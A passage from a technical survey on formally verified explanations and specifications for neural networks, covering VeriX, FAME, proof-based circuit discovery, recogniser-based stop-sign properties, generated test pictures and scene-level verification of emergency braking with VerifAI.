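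Their tool, VeriX, uses the verifier Marabou. VeriX changes one pixel at a time, measures how much the network's confidence changes, and then tries to free the least influential pixels first. Wu and colleagues tested it on MNIST digits with ε at 5% and on pictures of German road signs with ε at 0.5%. The table shows the average number of pixels in an explanation and the time it took to compute.

| Method | Digits: pixels | Digits: seconds | Signs: pixels | Signs: seconds |
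|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX, least influential pixels first | 180.6 | 175 | 357.0 | 854 |
| VeriX, random order | 294.2 | 157 | 383.5 | 814 |
| VeriX, least influential first, with a less exact verifier | 330.8 | 106 | 385.2 | 858 |
| LIME | 432.8 | 9 | 452.9 | 8 |

LIME, a widely used explanation method without proofs, fits a simple model to the network's outputs on inputs near the given one. It is far faster, but nothing guarantees that the features it selects determine the classification. When VeriX uses the less exact verifier, DeepPoly, the verifier often fails to establish whether the classification can change. VeriX then has to keep the pixel being tested in the explanation. The guarantee still holds, but the explanation for a digit grows from 23% of the picture to 42%.

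Wu and colleagues also examined Anchors, a method that uses samples to look for parts of a picture that are almost sufficient for its classification. For each of 100 digits and 100 signs, they kept the selected parts and overlaid the rest with other pictures from the same collection, 1,000 times. Only 37 digits and 15 signs kept the same classification every time. They compared this with a robustness of 100% for VeriX. The comparison is uneven because VeriX's guarantee covers changes of at most 5% or 0.5% per pixel, whereas overlaying another picture changes many pixels by much more.

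The explanations for road signs mostly lie inside the sign, such as on the arrow of a "keep right" sign or the number on a speed limit sign. For digits, they also include many background pixels. In one picture of a 1, the counterexamples show that some of these pixels are included because the network could otherwise answer 8, 5 or 2. The network therefore relies on the absence of strokes as well as their presence.

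A third test used a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the centre line of a taxiway, based on a greyscale picture of 27 by 54 pixels from a camera on the wing. Because the output is a number, the condition to prove is that the estimate changes by no more than a fixed tolerance. The explanations include the centre line, a more distant line and a stretch of tarmac at the bottom of the picture. Wu and colleagues suggest that the network has to check that there is no line on that stretch.

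### How close an explanation is to the smallest one

Bassan and Katz let the free pixels take any value. This gives a stronger guarantee, but the set of possible pictures grows quickly as more pixels become free, which slows the verifier. One of their remedies is to test pixels in batches. A single call to the verifier replaces 400 if it proves that the 400 least important pixels can all vary together.

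They also estimate how far an explanation is from the smallest possible one. Every explanation must include any feature that can change the answer when changed alone, and at least one feature from any pair that can change the answer when changed together. For the three-bit network and the input (1, 1, 0), changing either of the first two bits changes the answer, so every explanation has at least two features. For (1, 1, 1), changing one bit doesn't change the answer, but changing any two does. An explanation must therefore contain at least one bit from each of the three pairs, which again takes two bits. In both cases, the explanation found earlier is as small as possible.

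Bassan and Katz tested this on two networks with 40 hidden units each, one for the digits in MNIST and one for the clothing in Fashion-MNIST. For each network, they chose the 100 pictures it was least confident about, since those most need explaining. The search finished within an hour for all the clothing pictures but for only 16% of the digits. When time ran out, the explanations for digits were on average at most 1.61 times as large as the smallest possible ones. They were also 9.7% smaller than those from an earlier verification method by Ignatiev and colleagues. Bassan and Katz left LIME out of the detailed comparison because, although fast, it very often gave sets that did not determine the network's answer.

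Bassan and Katz then grouped neighbouring pixels into patches, which they call bundles, and fixed or freed each patch as a whole. With bundles, every search finished, in about two minutes on average. The explanations for digits could be up to 5.13 times as large as the smallest set of single pixels, because a patch stays fixed even if only one of its pixels matters. Bassan and Katz still consider the bundled ones easier to understand, but they base this on looking at sample pictures themselves, which is weak evidence of how other people would judge the explanations.

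### Faster searches and larger networks

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) avoids the fixed order by calculating a limit on how much freeing each pixel can reduce the correct class's lead over each rival. Suppose the correct class leads one rival by at least 10 points and another by at least 20. The program uses a fast verification method to calculate that freeing pixel A reduces each lead by at most 3 points, freeing B reduces them by at most 2 and 8, and freeing C by at most 7 and 4. Freeing A and B together therefore reduces the leads by at most 5 and 11 points, so the correct class stays ahead and the program can free both pixels at once. Adding C would raise the first total to 12, which is more than 10, so C stays fixed for now.

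The limits in this calculation are conservative, especially when many pixels may change. FAME, the resulting tool, therefore repeats the calculation, assuming that only a few pixels change beyond those already free. This tightens the limits and usually lets the tool free more pixels.

Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+, a successor to VeriX that also tests pixels in batches. They used two kinds of small networks, one of them convolutional, meaning that each of its first units takes input from a small patch of the picture. They allowed changes of up to 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for signs. Each entry below gives the average number of features in the explanation and the time taken.

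| Network | VeriX+ | FAME alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 in 14 s | 225 in 9 s | 224 in 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 in 57 s | 122 in 6 s | 114 in 34 s |
| Signs, fully connected | 313 in 56 s | 333 in 5 s | 333 in 9 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 in 185 s | 322 in 7 s | 322 in 138 s |

FAME alone does not guarantee minimal explanations, because its fast verification method may keep a pixel in the explanation that could safely vary. Its explanations are still smaller than those of VeriX+ for three of the four networks, which is possible because a minimal explanation can be much larger than the smallest one. They are larger for the fully connected network for signs, although Boumazouza and colleagues write that FAME consistently produces smaller explanations.

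The paper also tests FAME on a larger network from the verification competition, which classifies CIFAR-10 photographs of 1,024 pixels. VeriX+ ran out of time or memory on this network. A single round of FAME freed fewer than six pixels on average, and repeated rounds freed 476 in about 32 minutes per photograph. The full procedure should free at least as many, but the paper reports only 241 and does not explain the difference. Even though the free pixels may change by only two brightness levels, the explanations contain 53% or 76% of the photograph, depending on which figure is right, so few people would find them helpful.

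The usual algorithm treats a verifier timeout as if the verifier had shown that the classification can change. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) instead distinguish pixels that the verifier proved harmless, pixels for which it found a counterexample, and pixels it could not decide.

One example is a small network for breast cancer data with nine inputs. With the usual algorithm, the verifier finds a counterexample for input 6 and runs out of time on inputs 7 and 9, so the explanation includes all three without distinguishing the timeouts from the counterexample. The new version marks input 7 as undecided and lets it vary in later queries, which makes counterexamples easier to find. The verifier then finds them for inputs 8 and 9. The explanation now has four inputs instead of three, but it shows that only input 7 is included because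 the verifier couldn't decide.

The difference matters more for large networks. For a digit classifier with about 230,000 ReLU units, the usual explanation of one picture covers much of it. In the new version, the pixels with counterexamples cover only a small part of the picture and suggest how the digit could turn into another one. De Palma and colleagues also speed up the search by reusing work from earlier queries, since consecutive queries differ only slightly.

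### Circuits inside the network

An explanation can also consist of parts of the network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how networks compute their answers, look for circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network that is supposed to produce a certain behaviour by itself. Researchers usually test a circuit by switching off the rest of the network, for instance by setting its values to zero, and comparing the outputs with those of the full network on some sample inputs.

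Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the samples with a proof. If C is the circuit and G the whole network, they require

for all z in Z, ‖C(z) − G(z)‖ ≤ δ

where Z contains every input within a small distance of some chosen pictures and δ is a tolerance. Checking this takes two copies of the network with a shared input, one of which has everything outside the circuit switched off. Dependency fairness uses a similar construction with two versions of an applicant.

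The search removes one part at a time and leaves it out if the circuit still meets the requirement. For digits, a part is a single unit. For the other collections, it is a filter, a group of units that detect the same pattern all over the picture. The table compares circuits found by sampling with circuits found by proof. "Agree" means the circuit stays within the tolerance throughout Z.

| Pictures | Sampling: parts | Sampling: agree | Sampling: seconds | Proof: parts | Proof: seconds |
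|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.2 | 19.2 | 2,971 |
| Digits | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.3 | 15.8 | 612 |
| Road signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.1 | 29.6 | 991 |
| Taxiway | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 | 6.8 | 180 |

The circuits found by proof all agree throughout Z and are only slightly larger than those found by sampling, most of which fail somewhere close to the pictures used to find them. This is a substantial criticism of testing on samples, although these networks are tiny compared with the language models that much circuit research is about.

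Setting the rest of the network to zero is also questionable, because those parts may never all be zero in normal use. Hadad and colleagues therefore prove a second property, in which the rest may take any values that some input in a given region would produce. Circuits found by setting the rest to zero had this property in 38% to 58% of cases, depending on the collection.

Minimality is harder to define for circuits than for pixels. Suppose a circuit has three parts. The first returns x₂, the other two return x₁, and the circuit outputs 1 if an odd number of the parts return 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel out, so the output is always x₂. Removing any single part changes the output, so the circuit looks minimal, but removing both copies of x₁ leaves the output unchanged. This cannot happen with pixels, because freeing more pixels only allows more pictures. Hadad and colleagues identify conditions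 under which a larger circuit is never worse than a smaller one, and prove that the simple search then finds a circuit from which no combination of parts can be removed.

The proofs establish that the circuit and the network give nearly the same outputs, but not what in the image the circuit responds to. Someone still has to work out whether a filter responds to a wing or to blue sky, and no verifier can check that interpretation without a definition of a wing.

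### What a set of pixels leaves open

The same difficulty applies to highlighted pixels in a picture. The proof shows only that these pixels, with exactly these values, are sufficient for the classification. If they cover the arrow on a road sign, a viewer may conclude that the network recognised the arrow. The network may be responding to the arrow's shape, its colour or the brightness of that area, and the proof does not show which.

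How sensible an explanation looks also depends on the order in which the program tries the pixels. Wu and colleagues show that a random order gives scattered explanations that make much less sense to a viewer. These explanations have the same guarantee as the neat ones. A neat explanation is partly the result of a good ordering rule, so it does not prove that the network reasons as people do.

The values that the free pixels may take matter just as much. For road signs, VeriX let them change by 0.5%, which is about one level on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. The proof therefore does not rule out that a different background would change the answer, although a viewer who sees only the arrow highlighted will probably assume that the network ignores the background. If the free pixels may take any value, the proof covers every background, but it also covers static or half of another digit.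 The explanation may then have to include extra pixels to guard against pictures that no camera would take. Wu and colleagues call unlimited changes unnecessary and unrealistic. A better set of allowed values would require a definition of realistic inputs, which is missing here as elsewhere.

Each explanation is also specific to a single input. When the other pixels can change without limit, it holds for all of the infinitely many pictures with the same values at the selected pixels, but another photograph of the same sign will almost never match hundreds of values exactly.

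### Whether an explanation is a specification

A network should be able to violate a specification. But every network has a sufficient explanation for every picture, because the whole picture always counts as one. Requiring a formal explanation for each answer therefore excludes no network, not even one that calls every seven a 1. VeriX explains wrong answers in the same way as right ones. Like the activation patterns for digits, the explanation comes from the network being examined. Alberti and colleagues list such explanations as specifications without discussing this problem.

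The formula for a sufficient explanation becomes a requirement on the network once someone chooses E, the set of pixels in the explanation, in advance. For a photograph of a road sign, a person could draw an outline around the sign and require that the pixels inside it be sufficient for the correct label. Checking this takes one call to the verifier, and a network that relies on the trees behind the sign can fail the check. The requirement is only a partial specification, because a network that labels every image "keep right" meets it for every "keep right" sign. The person who draws the outline must also decide how much the background may change. If it may change in any way, it could contain a second, larger sign, and the original label might no longer be the only acceptable answer.

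Dependency fairness requires that, for every applicant, all the entries except the protected attribute together be a sufficient explanation of the decision. Wu and colleagues also connect explanations to bias, suggesting that if a program that diagnoses skin diseases is biased, skin tone could appear in its explanations.

If skin tone is a separate input and changing it alone can change a patient's diagnosis, it belongs to every explanation of that diagnosis. But an explanation can also include an input that doesn't change the answer on its own. For the three-bit network and the input (1, 1, 1), one minimal explanation contains the first bit, yet changing only that bit doesn't change the answer. An explanation without skin tone therefore proves that no allowed change to skin tone alone would change this patient's diagnosis, while an explanation that includes it is only a reason to investigate.

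An explanation can also become a requirement for later versions of a network. If an expert approves the pixels that guaranteed the network's answer, developers can check that the same pixels still guarantee it after retraining. The expert's judgement about which pixels should matter applies only to that one stored picture. To require that a network recognise every stop sign by its lettering, developers would need a way to find the lettering in pictures that nobody has marked.

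## Stop signs, bird beaks and driving rules stated with the help of learned models

Nobody has a formula for "stop sign", but many networks recognise stop signs fairly well, so some researchers use such a network in place of the formula. The requirement "if the picture shows a stop sign, the car must slow down" becomes "if the network detects a stop sign, the car must slow down". The new version refers only to numbers a computer can calculate.

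### A stop sign as another network's answer

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, propose specifications that combine logic with trained networks. In their example, a network f receives a picture from a car's front camera and returns "left", "right", "accelerate" or "decelerate". They add a recogniser g, which receives the same picture and returns "yes" if it detects a stop sign. The property is

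for all x, g(x) = yes implies f(x) = decelerate

To check it, a verifier searches for a picture for which g returns "yes" and f returns anything except "decelerate". Xie and colleagues give every unit in both networks a variable and write an equation that links it to the units before it. They combine the equations, require both networks to receive the same picture, and search for a solution that violates the postcondition. The calculation treats the car's units and the specification's units the same way. They built this on the verifier Marabou and hardly had to change its core.

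Suppose a picture has only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, with values from 0 to 1. The recogniser returns "yes" if x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, and the car's network brakes if x₁ > 0.6. The verifier looks for values with x₁ + x₂ > 1.5 and x₁ ≤ 0.6. It can return x₁ = 0.55 and x₂ = 1, so the property fails. If developers retrain the car's network to brake whenever x₁ > 0.5, the property holds, because x₂ is at most 1 and a sum above 1.5 requires x₁ > 0.5.

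Developers can train the recogniser themselves, or researchers can share recognisers in public collections, as they already do with datasets. Xie and colleagues also suggest that a regulator or a testing body such as Germany's TÜV could provide a reference recogniser. Every manufacturer would then have to prove that its cars slow down whenever this recogniser returns "yes".

### Proofs that were probably empty

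The stop-sign property is only an illustration. In their experiments, Xie and colleagues tested a simpler property, that if a recogniser detects a particular digit or traffic sign, a classifier must give the same answer. They trained five pairs of networks for each of the ten digits in MNIST and each of ten German traffic signs. All the networks were tiny. The traffic-sign recognisers, for example, had 15 hidden units and took images of 16 by 16 pixels.

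For the digits, the verifier found counterexamples in every case except one, where it ran out of time. For the traffic signs, it proved the property for every pair. These were the only proofs among the study's 2,200 queries, which covered three kinds of property.

However, in the conference version of *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Kersting and Neider say they believe these proofs succeeded because the recognisers did not detect the signs at such a low resolution. If g never returns "yes", the property is true whatever f does, even if f answers "speed limit" to every picture. The longer preprint attributes the success to the low resolution but does not mention that the proofs may show nothing about f.

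Before relying on such a proof, one can check for this problem by running the recognisers on some real signs, or by using the verifier to search for a picture to which g returns "yes". If no such picture exists, the proof is useless.

The counterexamples for the digits are also hard to interpret. The property covers every array of pixels, including static. If g classifies some pattern of static as a 7 and the classifier does not, the verifier correctly reports a violation, even though the classifier made no mistake. Xie and colleagues don't show the counterexamples for this property, so the results don't establish that the classifiers misclassify actual digits.

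### A second network for realistic pictures

Xie and colleagues also use a learned model in place of the missing definition of a realistic picture. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer. It usually does this well only for pictures that resemble its training data. If A is the autoencoder, a property P can therefore be limited to realistic inputs as follows:

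for all x, if ‖A(x) − x‖ ≤ ε, then P holds for x

They used this to check whether a digit classifier is always confident in its answer. Without the autoencoder, the counterexamples were mostly noise, and none looked close to a digit from the collection. With it, the two counterexamples they show look much more like digits. These are more useful to developers, who can see what kind of picture makes the classifier unsure.

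The autoencoder is less convincing as a definition of realistic inputs. It has to reconstruct a reduced digit from the values of ten hidden units, with each of the 196 pixels off by no more than ε, which ranged from 0.05 to 0.14. Many genuine digits may fail this test, and a proof would not cover them. Xie and colleagues do not report how many pass.

The property also shows how easily a formula can differ from its description. The description requires the network to classify realistic pictures correctly and with high confidence. The formula requires high confidence whenever the network gives a particular answer, but it does not refer to the correct answer, so a network that confidently reads every 7 as a 1 could satisfy it.

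A trained network can serve as a complete functional specification. For their third property, Xie and colleagues required two networks to return nearly the same outputs for every input. If one network were known to be right, this property would specify each input's correct output, up to the tolerance. The verifier found counterexamples for every pair, which is unsurprising because the networks were trained separately and had to agree even on random noise.

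### A bird whose beak is hidden

*Talking with Verifiers* (Elboher, Peleg and colleagues, 2026) uses learned models to write the query, but the query contains only the network under test. The method starts from one photograph and a sentence such as "The bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded".

A large language model first extracts the object, "bird beak", and the operation, "occlude". Grounding DINO, a network that finds objects from a description in words, then draws a rectangle around the beak. The user looks at the rectangle and approves or rejects it. If the user rejects it, the process stops and returns "unknown". Otherwise, a program writes the query

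for all x′ in B, N(x′) = N(x)

where N is the classifier, x is the photograph, and B contains the versions of the photograph in which something masks the rectangle. An ordinary verifier can check this.

Elboher and colleagues tested two language models, GPT 5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, on requirements for bird photographs and for credit applications, and judged all the results by hand. The models identified the right object or attribute in 85% to 98% of cases and the right operation in 95% to 100%. For the credit applications, finding the matching input then only required looking up its position, which always worked.

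Finding the right part of a bird was much harder. The next table shows how often Grounding DINO succeeded when given either a full phrase, such as "the left cat", or only the object's name. A strict setting keeps only detections with higher confidence.

| Description | Setting | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Full phrase | Loose | 55% |
| Full phrase | Strict | 23% |
| Name only | Loose | 55% |
| Name only | Strict | 38% |
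| At least one of the four | | 83% |

In 83% of cases, at least one of the four settings gave the correct rectangle, but a working system would also need someone to pick it out. The program could show all four results to the user, who could then choose the correct one or reject them all if none was correct. Elboher and colleagues did not test their method with users.

The approval step makes these errors less harmful than those of a stop-sign recogniser. If the detector marks the tail instead of the beak, the user can see the mistake before the verifier starts. Once the user has approved a rectangle, the proof no longer depends on the detector. But each approval applies to only one photograph, and nobody could approve a recogniser's answers for the infinitely many pictures that the stop-sign property covers.

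Checking the rectangle doesn't reveal mistakes elsewhere in the translation. The original sentence requires the bird to be classified correctly, but the query, like local robustness, only requires the answer to stay the same. The study's classifier was 74.58% accurate, so for about one photograph in four, a proof would show that the network keeps giving the wrong species.

Other parts of a requirement can be lost entirely. One of the examples in *Talking with Verifiers* is "The credit decision should not change for applicants younger than 50." In the experiments, the language model had to return an attribute and one of three actions, "increase", "decrease" or "change", so it could return "age" and "change" but not the number 50. A parser could therefore score 100% while omitting the age limit.

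The formula also doesn't define "occluded" exactly. If it means filling the rectangle with grey, there is only one altered photograph, and running the classifier on it once is enough to check the property without a verifier. If the hidden pixels can take any value, a rectangle of 20 by 20 pixels has 1,200 colour values that can vary, and some combinations of them would show the beak of another species. The rectangle also includes some background, and Elboher and colleagues plan to replace it with an exact outline.

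They present the method as a demonstration and do not report how many of the resulting properties a verifier could prove. Their only complete example, about purple thorns in a photograph, ends with a counterexample. They also describe, but have not built, a version for sound, which could, for example, require that a network still detect a siren when drilling noise gets louder.

### Test pictures made from a requirement

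Mozumder and colleagues, whose rule about a vehicle in the same lane could not be written over pixels, use learned models to test networks instead of verifying them. This lets them use much larger models. They wrote 23 requirements for four collections of pictures:

| Pictures | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 6 | A very thick 3 must be labelled 3 |
| Celebrity faces | 6 | A person with eyeglasses and wavy hair must be labelled as wearing eyeglasses |
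| Driving simulator | 7 | In the rightmost lane, outside a junction, the network must not steer right |
| ImageNet | 4 | A single real animal with feathers, wings, a beak and two legs must be labelled as some kind of bird |

The preconditions use a fixed list of terms, such as "very thick" or "within 10 metres", and programs label each training picture with the terms that apply. For digits, a program measures height, thickness and slant. For faces and animals, a model answers questions about each picture, such as whether the animal has feathers.

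Mozumder and colleagues then selected the training pictures that satisfy a precondition and used them to adapt Flux, a text-to-image generator. This took about 50 to 85 minutes per requirement. The adaptation was needed because Flux alone, when asked for a vehicle close ahead in the same lane, produced plausible roads, but some cars were driving the wrong way and the camera angle varied. They produced 1,000 new pictures with each adapted generator, ran the network under test on them and checked the postcondition. They repeated this ten times.

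To measure consistency, they trained a classifier for each term and counted how many generated pictures met the precondition. Across the 19 requirements on digits, faces and driving, an average of 91.9% did. Driving had the lowest average, at 82.3%, with its seven rules ranging from 65% to 97%.

These figures depend on the classifiers, which had an average accuracy of 94.5%. For the rule about driving in the leftmost lane, whose figure was 65%, Mozumder and colleagues checked four pictures that the classifiers had rejected and found that three clearly satisfied the precondition. The classifier for wavy hair was right only 70.8% of the time, partly because people had labelled the data badly. Of ten faces labelled as having eyeglasses and wavy hair but rejected by the classifiers, one had no glasses and four did not have wavy hair.

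They measured realism with a standard score that compares generated pictures with real ones. For digits and driving, the adapted generators' pictures were on average 75% closer to the real ones than those from Flux alone. For faces, the improvement was only 1.3% with automatic labels and 26.4% with human ones, probably because Flux had already learned from huge numbers of faces.

### Which failures were real

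At least one test failed for 17 of the 19 requirements. For some requirements, including the rule about a vehicle in the same lane, more than a tenth of the tests failed. A failure is a false alarm if the picture does not meet the precondition, so Mozumder and colleagues examined 30 failures by hand for each case with a pass rate below 90%. All 300 pictures looked realistic to them. They estimate that false alarms make up less than 11.5% of tests for every requirement.

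That limit sounds better than it is, because it is a share of all tests, not of the failures. One rule requires the car to accelerate at a green light if no vehicle is within 10 metres in the same lane. About 11.3% of its tests failed, but all 30 of the failures examined showed a vehicle within 10 metres, so the network was right not to accelerate and the generator was at fault.

The generator had been trained on some pictures in which the next vehicle was 16 to 25 metres away, and it apparently could not reproduce distances exactly. Mozumder and colleagues removed these pictures and retrained the generator. Only one of 1,000 tests then failed, and the picture in that test did not meet the precondition either.

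In other cases, the requirement was too broad. The network often failed to slow down at a red or yellow light, but in the pictures where it failed, the red light was far down the road. Mozumder and colleagues suggest adding a limit such as "within 25 metres". Other requirements in the study have the same problem. The rule against steering right in the rightmost lane would forbid a car to follow a right-hand bend. Another requires a network to label any animal without limbs or ears as a snake, which is wrong for a slug.

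Some failures point to weaknesses in the networks. A comparison of the pictures of people with eyeglasses that the classifier got right and those it got wrong suggested that gender might affect its answers. On ImageNet, three leading classifiers passed between 93.7% and 99.5% of the tests. One of them tended to label insects, which have six legs, as ticks, which have eight.

Passing any number of tests does not prove that a network always follows a rule. Two of the driving rules had no failures in 10,000 tests. If the tests are independent, the failure rate is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. But that rate applies only to pictures from this generator, and dangerous scenes that it never produces remain untested.

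### What a missed stop sign does to the guarantee

A proof about the stop-sign property is also limited by a learned model, because it covers only the signs that the recogniser detects. Suppose the recogniser misses 5% of the stop signs that cars encounter. The car could drive past every one of them and still satisfy the property. In the two-pixel example, a sign half covered by snow might have the values 0.4 and 0.9. Their sum is 1.3, so the recogniser returns "no". The car does not brake, since 0.4 is less than 0.5, but the proof is still valid.

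The car provably slows down for the other 95% of signs. The proof therefore uses a measurement of the recogniser to limit the car's errors to at most 5% of stop signs. This is a guarantee, but engineers could get a similar estimate more easily by running the car's network on the pictures they used to test the recogniser.

The proof is more useful when many networks share one recogniser. A regulator could test a reference recogniser once on a very large collection of photographs. Manufacturers could then prove the property for each new version of their software without collecting and labelling more photographs. The 5% would still be an estimate, and it could be too low in a country or season that the photographs did not cover.

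The recogniser g can also make the opposite mistake, such as taking a red advertisement for a stop sign. The property then requires the car to slow down, and a car that correctly drives on violates it. Good results on photographs offer little protection, because the verifier searches all possible arrays of pixels and can find mistakes that no test on photographs would reveal.

Developers can make the recogniser return "yes" only when it is very confident, so that it raises fewer false alarms but misses more signs. This is usually the better choice for a precondition. The resulting requirement is weaker, but a good network can reasonably be expected to meet it.

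### Errors that both networks share

The recogniser's mistakes matter most when the car's network makes the same ones. If both networks learned from photographs taken in good weather, both may overlook signs covered in snow. A verifier cannot detect this, because it only searches for pictures on which the recogniser returns "yes" and the car does not slow down. Shared errors even make the property easier to prove. In the extreme case, the recogniser is the car's own sign detector, and if the car always brakes when that detector reports a sign, the property is true no matter how many signs the detector misses.

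Xie and colleagues therefore call it crucial to train the recogniser on different data from the classifier, and preferable to give it a different architecture. They did not fully follow the second recommendation themselves. For the digit property, the classifier and the recogniser both had three hidden layers of ten units.

A different architecture alone is probably not enough. The three ImageNet classifiers that Mozumder and colleagues tested have different architectures, but all three shared 36.3% of their failures on insects. If each had failed independently on 6.3% of the pictures, the share would have been about 0.1%. Many of the shared failures involved flowers, as in a picture of a moth on a daisy, where "daisy" is arguably an acceptable answer. The classifiers had all learned from the same collection, so this comparison doesn't measure how much different training data would help.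 Even with different training data, a barely visible sign would be hard for any network.

### Why a recogniser can be easier to build

The circularity objection is that if a recogniser were good enough to define "stop sign", a car could simply use it. The objection is weaker here because recognising stop signs is only part of driving. The recogniser only outputs "yes" or "no" for stop signs, whereas the car's network must also steer and react to everything else on the road. The recogniser may also output "no" in doubtful cases and, like a formula, may be too slow for use in traffic.

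This advantage shrinks when the network under test is itself a classifier. For the property that Xie and colleagues tested, the recogniser had to detect one kind of traffic sign, while the classifier had to distinguish 43 kinds. The recogniser's task was simpler but similar, and it involved the same blurred pictures.

It also helps if people can label the concept reliably. "Stop sign" is a good candidate, but "within 10 metres" is much harder because, as Mozumder and colleagues point out, people can't easily tell from a picture whether a vehicle is 9.5 or 10.5 metres away. A recogniser trained on people's labels would repeat their errors.

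A verifier has to analyse the recogniser together with the network under test, which limits how large the recogniser can be. Flux has 12 billion parameters, far too many for current verifiers, so Mozumder and colleagues can use it only to produce tests. The traffic-sign recognisers with 15 hidden units were small enough for a proof, but they apparently failed to recognise the signs.

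## Emergency braking, specified through the simulated scene and the whole vehicle

Engineers can also write the requirement for the whole vehicle instead of the network, so that they don't have to define a stop sign or a pedestrian. Seshia and colleagues proposed this in 2016 because they think most systems with a learned component are easier to specify as a whole.

In their 2018 survey, Seshia and colleagues apply the idea to automatic emergency braking. A camera sends pictures to a network that detects objects, a controller uses the network's output to decide when to brake, and the car's movement determines the next picture. The rule for the whole system is

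G [vehicle moving ⇒ distance(vehicle, obstacle) > Δ]

The rule requires that whenever the vehicle is moving, its distance to any obstacle exceeds Δ. It doesn't refer to pixels or the network.

### A rule about a whole drive

The rule is written in signal temporal logic, a language for statements about quantities that change over time, such as speed and distance. G means "always", as it does in the queries about text that a language model generates. The rule applies to a trace, the record of a whole drive, whereas each ACAS Xu property concerns a single answer.

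A program can also calculate by how much a trace satisfies or violates the rule. Suppose Δ is 1 metre and a braking car gets no closer than 1.25 metres to an obstacle. The smallest margin is 0.25 metres, so the rule holds. If the car is still moving 0.6 metres from the obstacle, the margin is −0.4 metres and the rule fails. A search program can use these margins to identify which drives came close to a violation.

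Like the rule against accelerating, this is a partial specification, because a car that never moves satisfies it. It can also be too strict, since a fixed limit of 1 metre would forbid a car from slowly passing a parked van half a metre away.

### One harmless miss and one collision

As Seshia and colleagues point out, "Not all misclassifications are equally important." Suppose a car drives at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres per hour), takes ten pictures per second, and brakes as soon as the network reports an obstacle in its path. The car travels 1.5 metres between pictures. If braking slows it by 6 metres per second every second, it needs 15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 metres to stop.

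A broken-down lorry comes into view 60 metres ahead. The network misses it in the first picture but detects it in the next, at 58.5 metres, and the car stops with almost 40 metres to spare.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 20 metres ahead. If the network detects the pedestrian at once, the car stops 1.25 metres away and satisfies the rule. If the network misses the pedestrian in one picture, the car starts braking at 18.5 metres, 25 centimetres too late, and hits the pedestrian at about 6 kilometres per hour.

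In both cases, the network missed an obstacle in one picture. A specification for single pictures would count the two errors equally, but the system rule distinguishes between them.

### From a scene to a picture

To check the system rule before the car is on the road, engineers need to produce the pictures that its camera would take. They start with a description s in the semantic feature space S, such as a red car 30 metres ahead in the same lane and a low sun. A rendering function R, in practice a simulator, turns s into a picture x, so R(s) = x.

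Seshia and colleagues use this to define a new kind of robustness:

for all s, s′, x and x′, if s ≈ s′, R(s) = x and R(s′) = x′, then f(x) ≈ f(x′)

The property requires similar scenes to produce similar outputs, even if their pixel values are very different. Turning the red car blue or moving it half a metre changes thousands of pixels but barely changes the description of the scene. Unlike the proofs for rotated digits, this property doesn't need a stored picture as a starting point.

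They deliberately leave open what counts as similar. If the network answers only "car" or "no car" and "similar" outputs must be identical, the property has the same flaw as global robustness, because a series of small steps can move the car out of the picture. The definition works better for outputs that can change gradually, such as an estimated distance.

### Searching scenes for violations

*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) describes a toolkit that searches for scenes in which the whole system breaks its rule. The user supplies a simulator, the system's software, the rule and a description of the possible scenes. That description can be a short program in Scenic, a language for scenes with random variation. For example, a program can place one car in a lane and another 5 to 8 metres behind it.

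VerifAI picks a scene, and the simulator runs it and returns a trace. A monitor calculates the margin by which the trace satisfies or violates the rule. Some search methods spread their samples over the possible scenes without using the margin. Others use it to choose the next scene, moving towards scenes with small or negative margins. VerifAI doesn't use the internals of the simulator or the network, so it can work with very large ones.

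In the first case study, a broken-down car and some traffic cones block the road. A network estimates the distance to the cones, and the self-driving car starts to change lanes when the estimate falls below 15 metres. Under the rule, the car must keep a minimum distance from the cones and must not overshoot while changing lanes. Dreossi and colleagues used VerifAI to vary the position and orientation of every object, the colour of the broken-down car, and the self-driving car's speed and reaction time.

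VerifAI found that the network failed to detect the cones when the car behind them was orange. The self-driving car then changed lanes too late and crashed into the broken-down car. Small changes to the pixels of a stored photograph would be unlikely to produce this scene, and nobody had to define a cone in terms of pixels to find the failure.

The second study recreates an accident in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2017. A self-driving car was going straight through a junction when a car turning left hit it. Two lanes of stopped traffic had hidden the cars from each other. In simulation, the researchers varied the starting positions and added a junction that warns the self-driving car, to work out how early the warning must come. A better vision network could not have replaced the warning, because the other car was hidden until just before the impact.

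In a third study, which involves no pictures, a network balances a pole on a moving cart. VerifAI varied the cart's starting position and angle and the pole's mass and length, and the network broke its rule in 38 of 1,000 simulations. According to the caption of the results, the samples were random, which would suggest a failure rate of about 4%. But the text describes a search guided towards failures. If the search was guided, the rate for random samples could be lower.

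VerifAI also collects the violations in a table with one column per scene feature, which can reveal what the violations have in common, such as the colour orange. Developers can use them as additional training data. If a search finds no violation, one may still exist in a scene it did not try.

### Giving "pedestrian" a formal meaning

Girard-Satabin and colleagues want proofs instead of samples. Their framework, CAMUS, makes the simulator part of the property:

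for all s in S, Φ(s, f(g(s)))

The simulator is g, the network is f, and the requirement is Φ, which can refer to the scene as well as the output. The rule from the Virginia driving code is then easy to write: for every scene s with a vehicle within 10 metres in the same lane, f(g(s)) must not be a positive acceleration. A pedestrian is whatever g draws when s contains a pedestrian. This definition is exact but may differ from what people mean by the word.

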